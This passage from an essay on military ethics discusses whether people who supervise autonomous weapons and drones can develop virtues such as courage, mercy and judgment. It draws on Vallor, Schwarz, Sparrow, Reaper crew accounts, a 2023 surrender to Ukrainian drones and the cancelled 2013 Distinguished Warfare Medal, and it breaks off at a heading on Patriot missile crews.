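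Technical literacy can supply some of the missing detail. Wiggins (2026) argues that people who use AI models must understand how these tools shape ethical decisions. A staff officer might know exactly how a program ranks targets and still not notice that he has stopped considering the ones at the bottom of the list. Wood and Rebera do not expect commanders to know as much as developers do. Commanders who only partly understand a system should limit where and how long it operates, and those without a minimal understanding should not deploy it.

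Humility and the willingness to override can conflict. When the software flags the man at the fence and his hands look empty, a soldier needs humility to remember that she may have missed a weapon, but she also needs courage to stop the machine. She has to consider how clear the video is, how the software has done with similar figures, and whether she has time to look again. She also has to weigh an innocent man's death against the danger to the people inside the base. These judgements take practical wisdom, which a soldier could still lack after memorising the whole table.

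An operator can override a machine to attack as well as to hold back. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz describes Ronald Arkin's design for an "ethical governor", software that blocks a weapon from firing when an attack would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Two operators acting together can override the block by entering a key. An operator with too much confidence in his own judgment would be most dangerous here, because his override could kill people in an attack that the software had blocked.

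### Vallor's technomoral virtues

Vallor proposed a broader list of twelve "technomoral" virtues in her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*. They include traditional virtues such as courage, honesty, justice and self-control, along with empathy, care, civility, humility, magnanimity, flexibility, perspective and what she calls technomoral wisdom. She draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ideas about how people cultivate character, including habituation, self-examination and attention to what matters morally. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants people to maintain and renew old virtues as their circumstances change, rather than adopt a new set.

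Wood and Rebera say that their intellectual virtues are close to Vallor's technomoral ones, and humility and courage appear on both lists. But Vallor's list also includes justice, empathy and care, which concern other people, whereas most of the six supervisory virtues concern the machine or the supervisor's own mind. A soldier could be alert, well informed and honest about her tiredness without caring much about the people the weapon might harm.

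Vallor also asks whether people should hand over some tasks at all. A chapter of her book considers how giving combat and caregiving to robots can harm human character. She agrees with the Confucian philosopher Mengzi that "a good human being will not avoid" some troubles. On this view, a commander might have reason to keep a decision about killing even when a machine could make it for her. Wood and Rebera also want commanders to keep most decisions, but mainly because opaque systems are risky and commanders still have spare capacity to make judgments.

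The reviewer suggests that flexibility and perspective may be features of every virtue rather than virtues in their own right. The same may be true of vigilance, since a merciful soldier needs it to notice who deserves mercy, but a burglar's lookout needs it too.

### Whether these are virtues or skills

Aristotle distinguishes skill from virtue by comparing deliberate errors with accidental ones. A potter who spoils a bowl on purpose may be a better potter than one who spoils it by accident, but someone who wrongs another person on purpose is worse than someone who does so by accident. An operator who sees that the weapon has targeted the wrong man and lets it fire out of spite is as skilled at monitoring as a conscientious colleague, but he is a much worse soldier.

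By this test, vigilance, technical literacy and calibrated trust are skills that people can use for good or bad ends. A war criminal, for example, also benefits from knowing when to trust his weapon. The courage to admit one's limits is a better candidate for a virtue, because a commander who deliberately hides her exhaustion shows that she lacks that courage. The willingness to override counts as a virtue only when the supervisor acts for good reasons.

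The objection is weaker than it first seems, because Vallor herself argues that virtue needs skill. The description of her 2016 book calls the technomoral virtues "specific skills and strengths of character". If supervision taught soldiers when to hold their fire, that would still be worth something, even if we called it a skill. The more serious problem is that supervisors may practise the wrong skills. Recognising a reason to spare a bathing man depends on how a soldier sees people, but supervisors spend much of their daily practice reading a machine.

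Wood and Rebera say little about this difficulty. Near the end of their paper, they suggest that attention to virtue may help soldiers replace lost technical skills with "humanistic" ones. But Vallor worries that soldiers will lose the humanistic skills themselves. To answer her, Wood and Rebera would have to show that supervision teaches those skills, but their paper mainly shows that supervision needs them.

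### Where the character comes from

Wood and Rebera set aside the basics of how to teach virtue, because armed forces, medicine and disaster response already have a literature on it. Their proposals deal mainly with people who lack the necessary character or judgment. They suggest that a superior should take the decision away from such people, just as a good officer gives a distressed soldier explicit orders and less freedom. This is sensible, but it protects the mission without teaching the soldier anything. It also relies on superiors who know their subordinates well and have developed good judgment themselves.

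The problem is worse if judgment is a limited resource, as Wood and Rebera describe it. Novices use more of it on each decision than veterans do, so they run out sooner. Under Wood and Rebera's rule, novices would have reason to delegate sooner and more often. They would then get less of the experience that makes decisions easier, and could remain novices for longer.

Wood and Rebera's partial answer is that people who lack experience should, if possible, put off using opaque systems until they have it. An army at peace could follow this advice by making young officers run exercises without the software for their first two years, but one that is losing officers in a war may have to put novices in charge of the machines at once. Wood and Rebera also concede that they have no sure way to protect a narrow skill that commanders always delegate first because delegating it saves the most effort.

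### Schwarz on taking responsibility

Wood and Rebera maintain that a machine can take over a person's tasks but never the responsibility for them. Responsibility may move from one person to another, but some human always has it. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz also accepts that responsibility in war "remains a human affair". But she doubts that talk of "responsible AI" captures what responsibility involves, because it tends to reduce ethics to legal and technical requirements.

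Schwarz argues in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that moral agency includes the capacity to *take* responsibility as well as to have it. Taking responsibility requires room to reflect on one's own position and on the people a decision affects. She thinks AI's emphasis on speed is "utterly incompatible" with such reflection. On this view, the soldier at the fence could be answerable for a death without having had the chance to take responsibility for the decision.

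*Silicon Valley Goes to War*, which Schwarz wrote several years earlier, makes a stronger claim. She argues that people who work inside fast digital systems adopt the machine's standards of speed and efficiency, and so lose skill as moral agents. She thinks this happens partly because many interfaces encourage users to act instead of waiting, and she compares this to the red symbol on a phone, which conditions its owner to expect and respond to messages. She acknowledges that researchers have studied this mainly in commercial products, so her extension of it to military screens is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

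If she is right, supervising could teach soldiers a false kind of vigilance, in which they respond promptly to every alert but never look at anything the software has not marked. Schwarz's objection to treating ethics as a problem of optimisation would also apply to the judgment meter, since a commander who budgets judgment in units comes close to doing that. Wood and Rebera offer the meter only as an illustration, but it fits awkwardly with their own view that many good human traits cannot be quantified.

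The argument from speed applies to some supervisors more than others. Wood and Rebera's commander can think before she switches anything on, because the enemy has not yet attacked. Armies can also slow some decisions down. In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published remarks that included a warning that "machine speed" can be a misnomer and a call to demand time for human judgment. And a person with long practice may respond well in seconds, as Vallor says of moral experts.

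Schwarz also objects that a targeting system turns a person into an object before any human considers him, and extra time would not solve this. When the soldier at the fence first sees the man, the software has already drawn a box around him and classed him as a threat. Schwarz wants people who work in war to become "habituated into thinking about humans as humans". Like Aristotle, she is asking for a habit, and none of the six supervisory virtues guarantees it. An army could help it form by showing soldiers plain video before the software draws its box, though they would lose some of the seconds the box was meant to save.

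## Drone crews: whether virtue survives distance from danger

Drone crews spend much of their working time watching video of people they may have to kill. They fire the missiles themselves, but they work in safety and know their enemies only from a screen. Some philosophers think these conditions are enough to undermine military virtue. If those philosophers are right, supervisors of autonomous weapons, who sit at similar screens and make fewer decisions, have even less chance of acquiring it.

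### What a Reaper crew does

The Reaper is a large armed drone that American and British crews control by satellite. A pilot flies it, a sensor operator works the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator supports them. Peter Lee's article *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with the Royal Air Force's Reaper community, whose crews worked in Nevada or Lincolnshire while their aircraft flew over Afghanistan and later Iraq and Syria. According to Forces News, the RAF gave Lee, one of its former chaplains, special access. The University of Portsmouth credits him with designing the ethics training that crews must now take, so he knows the crews unusually well but is not a detached observer.

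Drone crews spend most of a shift watching. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) describes crews who follow a man for days or weeks while he shops, worships and spends time with his wife and children. Dave Blair flew gunships in Iraq before he moved to drones, and Karen House counselled drone crews. A crew targeting a particular man may stay ready to fire for ten hours or more, waiting for him to move away from other people. But a crew protecting troops under fire may know almost nothing about the enemy except that he is shooting.

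Blair and House say that someone well above the drone crew authorises each strike. Lee's 2019 talk, also called *The Distance Paradox*, describes a strike he witnessed. The crew made quiet checks, and the controller who clears aircraft to attack said "Cleared hot". After a countdown the pilot squeezed the trigger, and Lee noticed that everyone, himself included, had stopped breathing.

Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* points out that the crew can still steer a missile away in flight if a civilian comes too close. Afterwards the crew watches the result. Blair and House describe a pilot, himself a parent, who waited for hours until his target had walked far enough from his child. The missile killed the man but not the child, who then went back and began to put the pieces of his father's body together. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

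Lee calls it a "paradox" that drone crews are far from their targets but see them close up. In January 1918 the British fighter pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet and could not see the individuals they killed. A Reaper crew sits much farther away than either, but at full zoom its view is about as close as McCudden's.

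### Four virtues that seem to need danger

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that a close view of the battlefield is enough to sustain virtue. In *War without virtue?* (2013), he argues that drone crews have little opportunity to practise courage, loyalty, honour or mercy.

Courage means facing fear, and a crew thousands of kilometres from the enemy has no injury to fear. Someone might answer that life-and-death decisions take moral courage, but Sparrow replies that surgeons and ambulance drivers make such decisions too. He also thinks crews seldom need courage to refuse illegal orders, because recordings protect anyone who refuses and make commanders careful about what they order.

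Loyalty requires a willingness to take risks and make sacrifices. A drone crew that saves a platoon with a well-timed missile risks nothing by doing so. Crew members may work long hours and turn down better jobs out of loyalty to their service, but civilian employees do the same for their companies.

Honour is a concern to live up to one's ideals. Soldiers sustain it partly by imagining how others judge them, including enemy soldiers and local civilians, but drone crews meet neither group. Sparrow also feels that killing people who cannot shoot back is somehow dishonourable, but admits that he finds this hard to justify, because war need not be fair and commanders ought to protect their troops. He suspects that the feeling reflects a political fear that, if fighting takes no courage, people will fight for causes they would never have risked their lives for. That is a good reason to worry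 about governments, but we can infer little from it about a pilot's character.

Of Sparrow's four arguments, the one about mercy matters most to the soldier at the fence. Mercy means sparing someone out of compassion when killing him would be justified. Sparrow sees two obstacles to it for drone crews. They often act on group decisions, so an individual may have no chance to be merciful. Video also may not convey enough of a person to arouse compassion. He suspects that even perfect pictures would not arouse it, though he does not defend this claim. Over time, crews who watch terrified people and cannot show them mercy may become callous.

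Sparrow accepts that soldiers might gladly trade the martial virtues for a better chance of keeping their legs, and that civilians might prefer more accurate weapons. He does not conclude that armies should give up drones, but he expects that wars will still require soldiers on the ground, and fears that an armed service shaped by safe jobs will lack the old virtues when it needs them.

### Whether safe courage is martial courage

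Jesse Kirkpatrick replied in 2015 that Sparrow's idea of risk was too narrow. Drone crews may suffer psychological harm, and someone who does the right thing may lose a career, a reputation or a marriage.

In *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, Sparrow (2015) accepts much of this. He cites two studies that found some crews suffer psychological problems, including symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, at rates comparable to those among pilots of crewed aircraft. He agrees that doing the job knowing this risk takes courage, and that a pilot who refuses to fire on people he believes to be civilians shows moral courage.

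Sparrow denies that the courage drone operators show in risking trauma or refusing improper orders is martial. Chaplains and medics also risk trauma, and military lawyers and supply officers sometimes have to refuse improper orders. If refusing to kill were the highest form of martial courage, a man who deserted on principle would be among the most martial soldiers. Sparrow allows one possible exception, for operators who kill with full awareness of what killing means. He finds mixed evidence on how many do. In some accounts operators struggle with what they have done, while in others they are eager to attack and trainers have to remind them that they are not just "shooting electrons".

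Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, argue that armies have always tried to teach more than contempt for death. They cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, a veteran of the Second World War, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than injury. Training in courage therefore has to address the fear of disgrace, which a drone pilot can feel as strongly as an infantryman.

Rebera and Wood also reply to objections about loyalty and honour. They argue that soldiers learn loyalty to a regiment or a constitution as well as to the person beside them, and that a drone pilot can protect comrades he has never met. On honour, they point out that soldiers may lawfully shoot at fleeing enemies who cannot shoot back at that moment. The reply about honour only partly succeeds, because fleeing soldiers could shoot back earlier and may do so again once they regroup, whereas a man targeted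 by a Reaper drone may never be able to threaten its crew. But he may still threaten other people, and Rebera and Wood could say that this is what matters.

Olsthoorn, in *Ethics for Drone Operators*, calls the dispute between Sparrow and Kirkpatrick "somewhat semantic", and retells a case from Lee that shows why. An acting sergeant was on her first day overseeing a Reaper crew, which was watching a Taliban target on a motorbike. Everyone else present thought the object on the back seat was a parcel, but she insisted, correctly, that it was a child. An army has reason to want such courage whether or not it counts as martial courage.

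Olsthoorn adds that she would have been just as brave if the object had turned out to be a parcel, but might have found it harder to speak up the next time. Supervisors of autonomous weapons face the same difficulty. Someone who stops a weapon needlessly may still have acted well, but will learn to keep quiet if the unit mocks them for it.

### Empathy, agreement and moral injury

Blair and House deny that distance makes killing impersonal. They think the bond between a crew and its target depends on how clearly and how long the crew can see him. Crews also have to imagine themselves in his place. A sensor operator may think that he himself would run if he heard the missile coming, and shift the crosshairs in case the target does the same.

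Imagining what a man will do next makes it harder for a drone crew to forget that he is a person, so this kind of empathy could support mercy in a crew that already cares about him. It is not yet compassion, because a hunter can predict where a deer will run without pitying it.

Blair and House expected crews to suffer more as they came to know their targets better. With some targets they saw the opposite, which they explain by distinguishing two kinds of enemy. A "tragic" enemy fights for understandable reasons, as a conscript does, and killing him becomes more distressing the better a crew knows him. With a "malicious" enemy, such as an Islamic State leader responsible for rapes and beheadings, distress rises at first, as the crew sees that he is human, and then falls as it learns what he has done. On this account, the risk of moral injury is greatest when a crew can see a man clearly but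 does not know why he has to die.

Commanders can reduce that risk by giving crews information and time to discuss it, so they can judge for themselves whether a strike is right. Blair and House report that crews reasoned carefully about this during the quiet hours of watching. They did not always agree, and Blair once got into a shouting match with a colleague who doubted the case for a target.

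They offer no figures for this pattern, which they infer from crews they worked with. A lack of distress also does not show that a crew judged correctly. Crews learn most of what they know about a man's crimes from the organisation that wants him dead. If its intelligence were wrong, a crew might agree to the strike after careful discussion and feel no guilt about killing an innocent man.

Exhaustion can also stop the reasoning. Blair and House describe crews who killed so often that they could not remember everyone they had killed. After a strike, crews reviewed the missile's angle and timing and moved on to the next strike, with little time to consider what the death meant. The likelier cause here is overwork, which an air force can reduce, rather than the distance that Sparrow predicted would make crews callous. In October 2020, the US Air Force gave a drone unit its first protected break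 from combat, lasting 60 days, according to Balloons to Drones' *Flipping the Script*.

Some of drone crews' worst experiences involve no decision. A British sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo came home from three days of canoeing and abseiling with local schoolchildren, and eighteen hours later he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to stop it. Lee also quotes a US Air Force surgeon's report that nearly one in five of the service's imagery analysts had witnessed a rape in the past year. These people fully felt the moral stakes but could not act, so the experience could hurt them without giving them practice in making decisions.

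### Stricter rules for safer soldiers

By contrast, Marcus Schulzke and Neil Renic think that soldiers who, like drone crews, fight without danger should rely more on rules and less on virtues.

Schulzke's argument, as Rebera and Wood reconstruct it, begins with the claim that rules make soldiers' conduct more consistent and easier for others to check. These advantages may matter little in a firefight, because it is unfair to expect frightened soldiers to interpret complicated rules. A drone crew has more time and can usually delay a strike without endangering itself, so an army can reasonably hold it to stricter rules.

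Renic argues from history that as submarines, snipers and bombers reduced the danger to those who used them, the ideal of the good fighter came to depend less on accepting risk and more on restraint and respect for the rules of war. Rebera and Wood reply that he describes this change without showing that it was for the better, and that his account leaves room for virtues other than physical courage. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, a review of Renic's 2020 book, accuses him of confusing an unequal fight with a wrongful one.

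Rebera and Wood's main reply to Schulzke is that rules are clearest where soldiers least need them. A decent soldier can usually see what to do in an easy case without consulting a rule, but in a hard case the rule itself needs interpretation. The laws of war forbid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A crew can know this rule by heart and still not know whether killing a bomb-maker would justify killing the two people in the next room.

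They go too far when they add that soldiers should distrust a rule that gives a clear answer where virtue does not. An interrogator may feel torn about torturing a prisoner who might know where a bomb is. The ban on torture is clear, and he should follow it, because the people who made the rule had longer to think and were not afraid of the bomb. Olsthoorn uses torture as an example of a decision that armies rightly do not leave to individuals. He also notes that a clear rule can turn a dilemma into a test of integrity, in which the soldier knows what is right and only has to resist pressure to do something else.

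The example of the child on the motorbike supports the case for judgment better than any argument about interpretation does. The people in the room needed to see that there was a child. They were sure that they were looking at a parcel, so a stricter rule about taking care around children would have made no difference.

Rebera and Wood reach a fairly modest conclusion. They concede that in hard cases virtue is no faster or more reliable than rules, and they think soldiers need practical wisdom whichever moral theory their army teaches. They also think others should be less forgiving of mistakes by crews out of danger, because those crews have more time to think. They warn crews against relying too heavily on a computer's output and against being too quick to doubt a subordinate's word.

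### The surrender of Ruslan Anitin

Rebera and Wood's main evidence against Sparrow on mercy comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian drones hunted Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, up and down his trench. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered the pilots to take him prisoner, and the Ukrainians guided him to their positions. The pilot who had first made contact said that Anitin had killed Ukrainian soldiers but "I still felt sorry for him".

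Sparrow suspects that no camera can convey enough of a person to sustain real compassion. The pilot's pity is strong evidence against this, since a single case can refute a claim that something never happens. He could insist that the pity was not real compassion, but then it is hard to see what evidence would change his mind.

The case is weaker evidence that drone pilots can practise mercy. The pilot felt pity, but the officers made the decision, so he had only part of the choice that Sparrow thinks mercy requires. It is also unclear whether sparing Anitin was mercy. The laws of war forbid attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, so if his surrender was clear, the officers did what the law required. If they had real grounds to fear a trick, they took a risk for his sake, and "mercy" fits better.

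One surrender also cannot show how often drone pilots spare people, because a newspaper is more likely to report a man who surrendered to a drone than one who raised his hands and was killed. The case does not show where the pilot's pity came from, either. He may have learned it at home, as Hovd would expect, and kept it despite his work.

Rebera and Wood have another use for the story, which is to give soldiers new examples to imitate. The story does not have to be typical to serve that purpose. A recruit who hears how the pilots hesitated learns that a man on a screen can surrender and that a good pilot watches for it.

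### Operators within the enemy's reach

The Ukrainian pilots also differed from the crews Sparrow had in mind. Rebera and Wood point out that the Ukrainians work close to the front and face an almost constant risk of death. Some American drone units in Afghanistan flew from forward bases where they could come under mortar fire. Sparrow accepts that drones do not in themselves make their crews safe, since a well-armed enemy could fire cruise missiles at their bases. In such a war, the crews would need physical courage to report for duty, though he notes that the janitors at those bases would too.

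Danger restores the need for physical courage, and for loyalty in Sparrow's sense, because people who may die together have to rely on each other. It does not obviously help with mercy. A pilot in a dugout who has heard shells all morning has more reason to be frightened and angry than a crew in Nevada, and less time to watch one man. Sparrow says that fear can lead soldiers to break the laws of war. Rebera and Wood's demand for higher standards therefore applies more to the Nevada crew, and the restraint Anitin's captors showed him is more impressive if they were in danger themselves.

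Machine guidance could make mercy harder by forcing the pilot to decide earlier. A pilot who steers a small attack drone by hand until it hits can turn it away at the last second if a man raises his hands. If software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the video link, the pilot still chooses whom to attack, but his last chance to spare the man comes before the man has noticed the drone and had a reason to surrender. If Anitin had faced such a drone, the pilot might not have seen him plead.

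The effect of guidance depends on the pilot's link to the weapon. If he still has video and can call off the attack, as a Reaper crew can while its missile is in flight, guidance may even help him, because he can stop concentrating on steering and look at the man he is targeting.

### Applying the conditions of practice

Reaper crews meet most of the five conditions under which a role is likely to teach moral skill. They make real decisions often. Even when a commander has authorised a strike, the crew has to judge who is nearby and when to fire. They may have hours to think, though exhaustion can keep them from using that time well. They work beside colleagues who can correct them, but who may not be very experienced, since Blair and House say American lieutenants take command of an aircraft within months of becoming officers. They also plainly feel the moral stakes.

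Drone crews also get feedback on their strikes. In 2011 a British Reaper strike in Afghanistan killed four civilians travelling in lorries that carried explosives. Many reviews followed, and the Reaper force was determined not to let it happen again, according to Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview* of Lee's *Reaper Force*. Lee reports in *Remoteness, Risk and Aircrew Ethos* that the Ministry of Defence found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The force could therefore learn from the strike even though the crew had broken no rules. Video is less help when the intelligence may be wrong, because it can show that a missile hit the right car but not whether the information about the driver was true.

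It is harder to say whether the work makes crews wiser. Blair and House believe that crews become proficient in moral reasoning with practice, as they do in flying, but this is the testimony of two insiders. Many of the RAF's Reaper personnel had already served on fast jets, helicopters or patrol aircraft, and some came from the army or the Royal Marines, so they may have developed their judgment before they worked on drones. Researchers could test the claim better by following recruits with no earlier experience of war through their first years on drones.

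Even a good result would not settle the question about autonomous weapons. The Reaper crews and Anitin's captors suggest that people can recognise a human being on a screen and care what happens to him, so the screen alone need not stop the soldier at the fence from doing the same. But a Reaper crew decides when to fire, sees what follows and may have watched the man for days, while the soldier at the fence has only seconds and may never learn who he was. An army could reduce this difference by telling her the outcomes and letting her watch the area for weeks before the weapon is activated. Without such changes, her worst days would resemble Simmo's, except that she would have had a few seconds to prevent the death.

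## The 2013 Distinguished Warfare Medal and the standing of remote skill

In 2013 the US Department of Defense created a medal for drone crews and cyber specialists, then cancelled it two months later. The dispute was about how much honour soldiers deserve for fighting from a safe distance. This dispute bears on whether these soldiers can acquire military virtues, because soldiers learn what good conduct is partly from the people their service holds up as examples.

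### From announcement to cancellation

Leon Panetta, the departing secretary of defense, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal on 13 February 2013. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Press Briefing by Secretary Panetta from the Pentagon* (2013), he said that remotely piloted aircraft and cyber systems now let Americans change the course of a battle from far away, but existing medals did not recognise this work. The Distinguished Flying Cross, for example, goes only to people who were aboard an aircraft or spacecraft. The new medal would reward extraordinary achievements that directly affected combat but involved neither valour nor physical risk.

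According to Byron, in *AF releases criteria for new combat medal*, the medal was for single acts and required hands-on use of a weapons system. Garamone (2013), in *New medal to retain place in order of precedence*, writes that a drone operator might earn it by dropping a bomb, or a cyber specialist by fending off an attack on a network. Garamone adds that a senior commander had to certify the effect and that the head of the recipient's service had to approve the award personally.

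In the official order of precedence for American medals, the Distinguished Warfare Medal was to rank just below the Distinguished Flying Cross and just above the Bronze Star. That put it above the Purple Heart, which goes to troops wounded or killed by the enemy. The Pentagon's press secretary, George Little, defended the ranking on 19 February, saying that the department had taken into account how rarely it expected to award the medal.

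Veterans' groups protested, and critics called the award the "Nintendo medal", as KPBS's *Pentagon Announce Drone Medal Demotion Today* (2013) reports. On 26 February Representative Duncan Hunter, a former marine, introduced a bill to rank the medal below the Purple Heart. The bill had 98 Republican and 33 Democratic sponsors but died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB833* (2013). Senator Jon Tester filed a bill to rank the medal below the Bronze Star as well, and 22 senators wrote to the new secretary of defense, Chuck Hagel, asking him to reconsider.

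Hagel halted production on 12 March and ordered a review. On 15 April he cancelled the medal, as Garamone (2013) reports in *Hagel eliminates Distinguished Warfare Medal*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had supported the medal in February, now recommended a small device that troops could attach to existing medals. Hagel said "misconceptions" about the medal's rank had distracted people from its purpose. It is unclear what these were, since the critics had stated the rank correctly.

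### Rank, danger and remote killing

Many critics objected only to the medal's rank. John Hamilton, who led the Veterans of Foreign Wars and had been wounded as a marine in Vietnam, accepted that people far from the fight affect the battlefield in real time. But he argued, in a statement from the VFW (2013), that medals soldiers can earn only in direct combat must mean more. Hunter's bill would also have kept the medal but lowered its rank.

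However, the order of precedence does not depend only on danger. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 1348.33, Volume 3, Manual of Military Decorations and Awards* (2016) places the Legion of Merit, which officers can earn in peacetime, above both the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. A soldier wounded by the enemy is entitled to the Purple Heart whatever he was doing at the time, so that medal does not reward achievement.

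The Bronze Star can reward good service without any act of valour, and until 2016 not every recipient had to have faced hostile action or a significant risk of it. One senator nevertheless told Congress that the Bronze Star and Purple Heart recognise valour and heroism on the battlefield (Congressional Record, 2013). James Koutz, the commander of the American Legion, made a more careful comparison. The American Legion's *Distinguished Warfare Medal cancelled* reports that he objected to ranking the new medal above a Bronze Star with a "V", the small letter that marks valour. He was right that a drone operator's medal could have outranked one that a soldier received for courage under fire. The department could hardly avoid this if it wanted to rank the new medal above other Bronze Stars, because all Bronze Stars share one place in the order of precedence.

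Others thought that physical danger should set combat honours apart. Tester argued that those who serve in the theatre of war run greater risks, and that the country should fully acknowledge them. In a memorandum quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Distinguished Warfare Medal Eliminated*, Hagel reserved existing combat medals for those who "incur the physical risk and hardship of combat" or who show valour or suffer wounds. The lack of physical risk is a good reason not to call a drone crew's achievement valour, but Panetta had not called it that. It is a weaker reason to deny the crew a medal, since the armed forces already give many medals for work done in safety.

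Eric Mathewson, an air force colonel and drone operator, wanted to redefine valour. Government Executive's *Drones, Valor, and the Future of the Military* quotes his view that it means "doing what is right for the right reasons" rather than risking one's life. His definition resembles Aristotle's account of virtue in general. But it would make an honest supply clerk valiant, and the armed forces would need another word for courage under fire.

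A deeper objection is that nobody should receive honours for killing people who cannot fight back. The same essay cites Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, who holds that the right to kill in war rests on self-defence between sides that put each other at risk. If Kahn is right, lowering the medal's rank would not have helped, and cancelling it would not have stopped the killing. His principle also counts against firing cruise missiles at an enemy who has none, but it gives no reason to deny a medal to a cyber specialist who protects a network and kills nobody.

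Sparrow (2015), in *Drones, courage, and military culture*, takes the controversy as a sign that the public and parts of the military doubt whether drone operators are really "at war". Hamilton's statement, however, suggests that some critics accepted that drone operators were at war but thought that others risked more in it.

### The letter R

Hagel asked for the new device's criteria within 90 days, but the Pentagon did not authorise it until January 2016. *Pentagon Debuts 'R' Award Device for Drone Warfare to Mixed Reviews* (2016) describes it as a quarter-inch bronze letter "R", for "remote". The same reform added a "C" for achievement under combat conditions and limited the "V" to valour. The letters therefore show whether the wearer was in danger, which answers much of the objection about physical risk.

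The U.S. Department of Defense sets the rules for the "R" device in *DoD Instruction 1348.33, DoD Military Decorations and Awards Program* (2016), last amended in July 2024. To earn an "R", someone must use a weapon system hands-on, or carry out "other warfighting activities", with a direct and immediate impact on an operation. Impact here means the outcome of an engagement or "specific effects on a target". The person must not have faced a significant risk of hostile action, and the award must be for a specific achievement, not long service. The U.S. Air Force's *Award Devices* adds that normal duty does not qualify, and gives saving lives on the ground as an example of what does.

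Oddly, this compromise allows a drone operator to receive a higher award than the cancelled medal that caused the protest, because an "R" can go on a Legion of Merit. The early recipients got more modest awards. *Marine Corps Awards First 'Remote' Devices to Drone Operators* (2017) reports that two marine sergeants received the device on achievement medals in December 2017.

The air force presented its first "R" devices in July 2018, and one of the crews had shown restraint. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force awards first Remote device* describes a pilot and sensor operator scouting ahead of friendly troops when they saw a truck with a heavy machine gun. The truck kept driving out of a garage, firing at the troops and going back in. A large group of adults and children stood in an alley across the street. The crew judged that the gunfire was not yet effective, waited until the truck had returned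 to the garage, and destroyed it with their only missile.

The air force said it had considered critical thinking, leadership and strategic importance when choosing whom to honour, so an award for effects can also honour moral judgment. But if the truck had driven away for good while the crew waited, a commander would have struggled to justify an "R", because their decision, though just as careful, would have had no effect on a target.

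### How honour might teach virtue

Sparrow gives the main reason for thinking that recognition affects character. He argues that people develop and exercise virtues partly with the support of a community that values them, so examples of good conduct matter a great deal. A recruit who hears about the truck learns that a good crew looks across the street before it fires. Rebera and Wood hoped that soldiers would learn in a similar way from the story of Ruslan Anitin's surrender. When the service awards a medal, it can choose the story itself.

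Sparrow also expects the influence to extend beyond the people who fly drones. If the public comes to believe that the armed forces no longer need or value physical courage, people who prize it may not enlist, and serving soldiers may find it harder to stay courageous. He accepts that a service could still praise and reward moral courage. On this account, the effect depends on which qualities a service chooses to praise.

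A medal may praise the wrong virtues. Another crew at the 2018 ceremony had taken part in a 74-day search for a senior terrorist, then used a laser to guide the weapon that killed him, which another aircraft had released. A recruit could learn patience and technical skill from this story without learning anything about when to hold fire. The effects of a strike also depend on luck. If two crews make the same careful decision and one crew's missile fails, only the other crew has an impact to report.

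Secrecy weakens the lesson further. The air force identified its honoured crews by first name only, and their commander said much of the world would never know the details of what they did. By contrast, the Pentagon lists recipients of its five highest awards for valour on a public website, with exceptions for security and privacy. Drone crews may still hear about good decisions from colleagues, but recruits elsewhere will probably hear less about those decisions than about an infantryman's bravery.

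People can also act well without any prospect of honour. The strike that ended the 74-day search took place in February 2016, more than a year before the air force published its criteria for the "R". "I went home that night and I knew what I did," one of the pilots said. Some of the people the 2013 medal was meant to honour were unsure they needed it. Prevot (2013), in *Department of Defense approves new achievement medal*, quotes Randy Manix, an army electronic warfare officer, who said his work directly affected the war but doubted that it required a special medal.

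Wanting a medal can get in the way of virtue. A pilot who spares civilians to win an award is not yet doing the right thing for its own sake, as Aristotle requires. Still, praise may help beginners who do not yet see why the act is good. Sparrow cites no study of whether medals change how recruits behave. Recruits might learn more from a respected sergeant's remark at the end of a shift than from a medal.

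Operators may also learn from others' contempt. Those who hear their work compared to a video game may find it easier to treat it as one.

### What an award for supervision would have to recognise

Suppose the soldier watching the fence worked from another country, out of danger, and might qualify for an "R". If the weapon correctly stopped an attack, she would have done nothing with her hands. If she stopped it from shooting the man with empty hands, he would walk away, so there would be no effect on a target. The phrase "other warfighting activities" might cover her decision to stop the weapon, but the air force's version of the rule mentions only the use of a weapon system.

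Some refusals to let a weapon fire leave evidence. If a supervisor stopped it from firing on a returning patrol, the army would know whose lives she had saved and could easily write the medal citation. If she spared a stranger who then wandered off, the army would have no such evidence, although that decision may have taken better judgment.

To give an award for supervision, reviewers would therefore have to judge her decision by what she could see and know at the time. Recordings make this possible, because reviewers could watch the same few seconds of video she saw. They would also have to be willing to honour a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If the man had been hiding a grenade, she might have judged well and still let an attacker through, and few armies would find it easy to decorate her for that.

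Counting interventions would not work. Suppose the weapon flags 100 people in a year and is wrong about five of them. One soldier stops it in only those five cases. Another stops it 30 times, including the same five, and so lets 25 attackers approach the base. The second soldier is the worse supervisor, but would rank first if the army counted interventions and would tie with the first if it counted innocent people saved. A third soldier, whose weapon made no mistakes that year, might have been just as watchful as the first but would have no interventions or lives saved to count.

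To recognise that third soldier, reviewers would have to examine a sample of her ordinary shifts, including the times she rightly let the weapon fire. The "R" excludes such steady work, but the Legion of Merit and other medals already reward service over a long period, so the armed forces would not need a new principle.

They would, however, need to change who decides on nominations. Under the air force's rules for the "R", any colonel in the nominee's chain of command may reject a nomination. An operator who had the moral courage to stop an attack that her colonel wanted could be honoured for it only if that colonel consented.

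## Patriot missile crews in 2003: how supervision became passive

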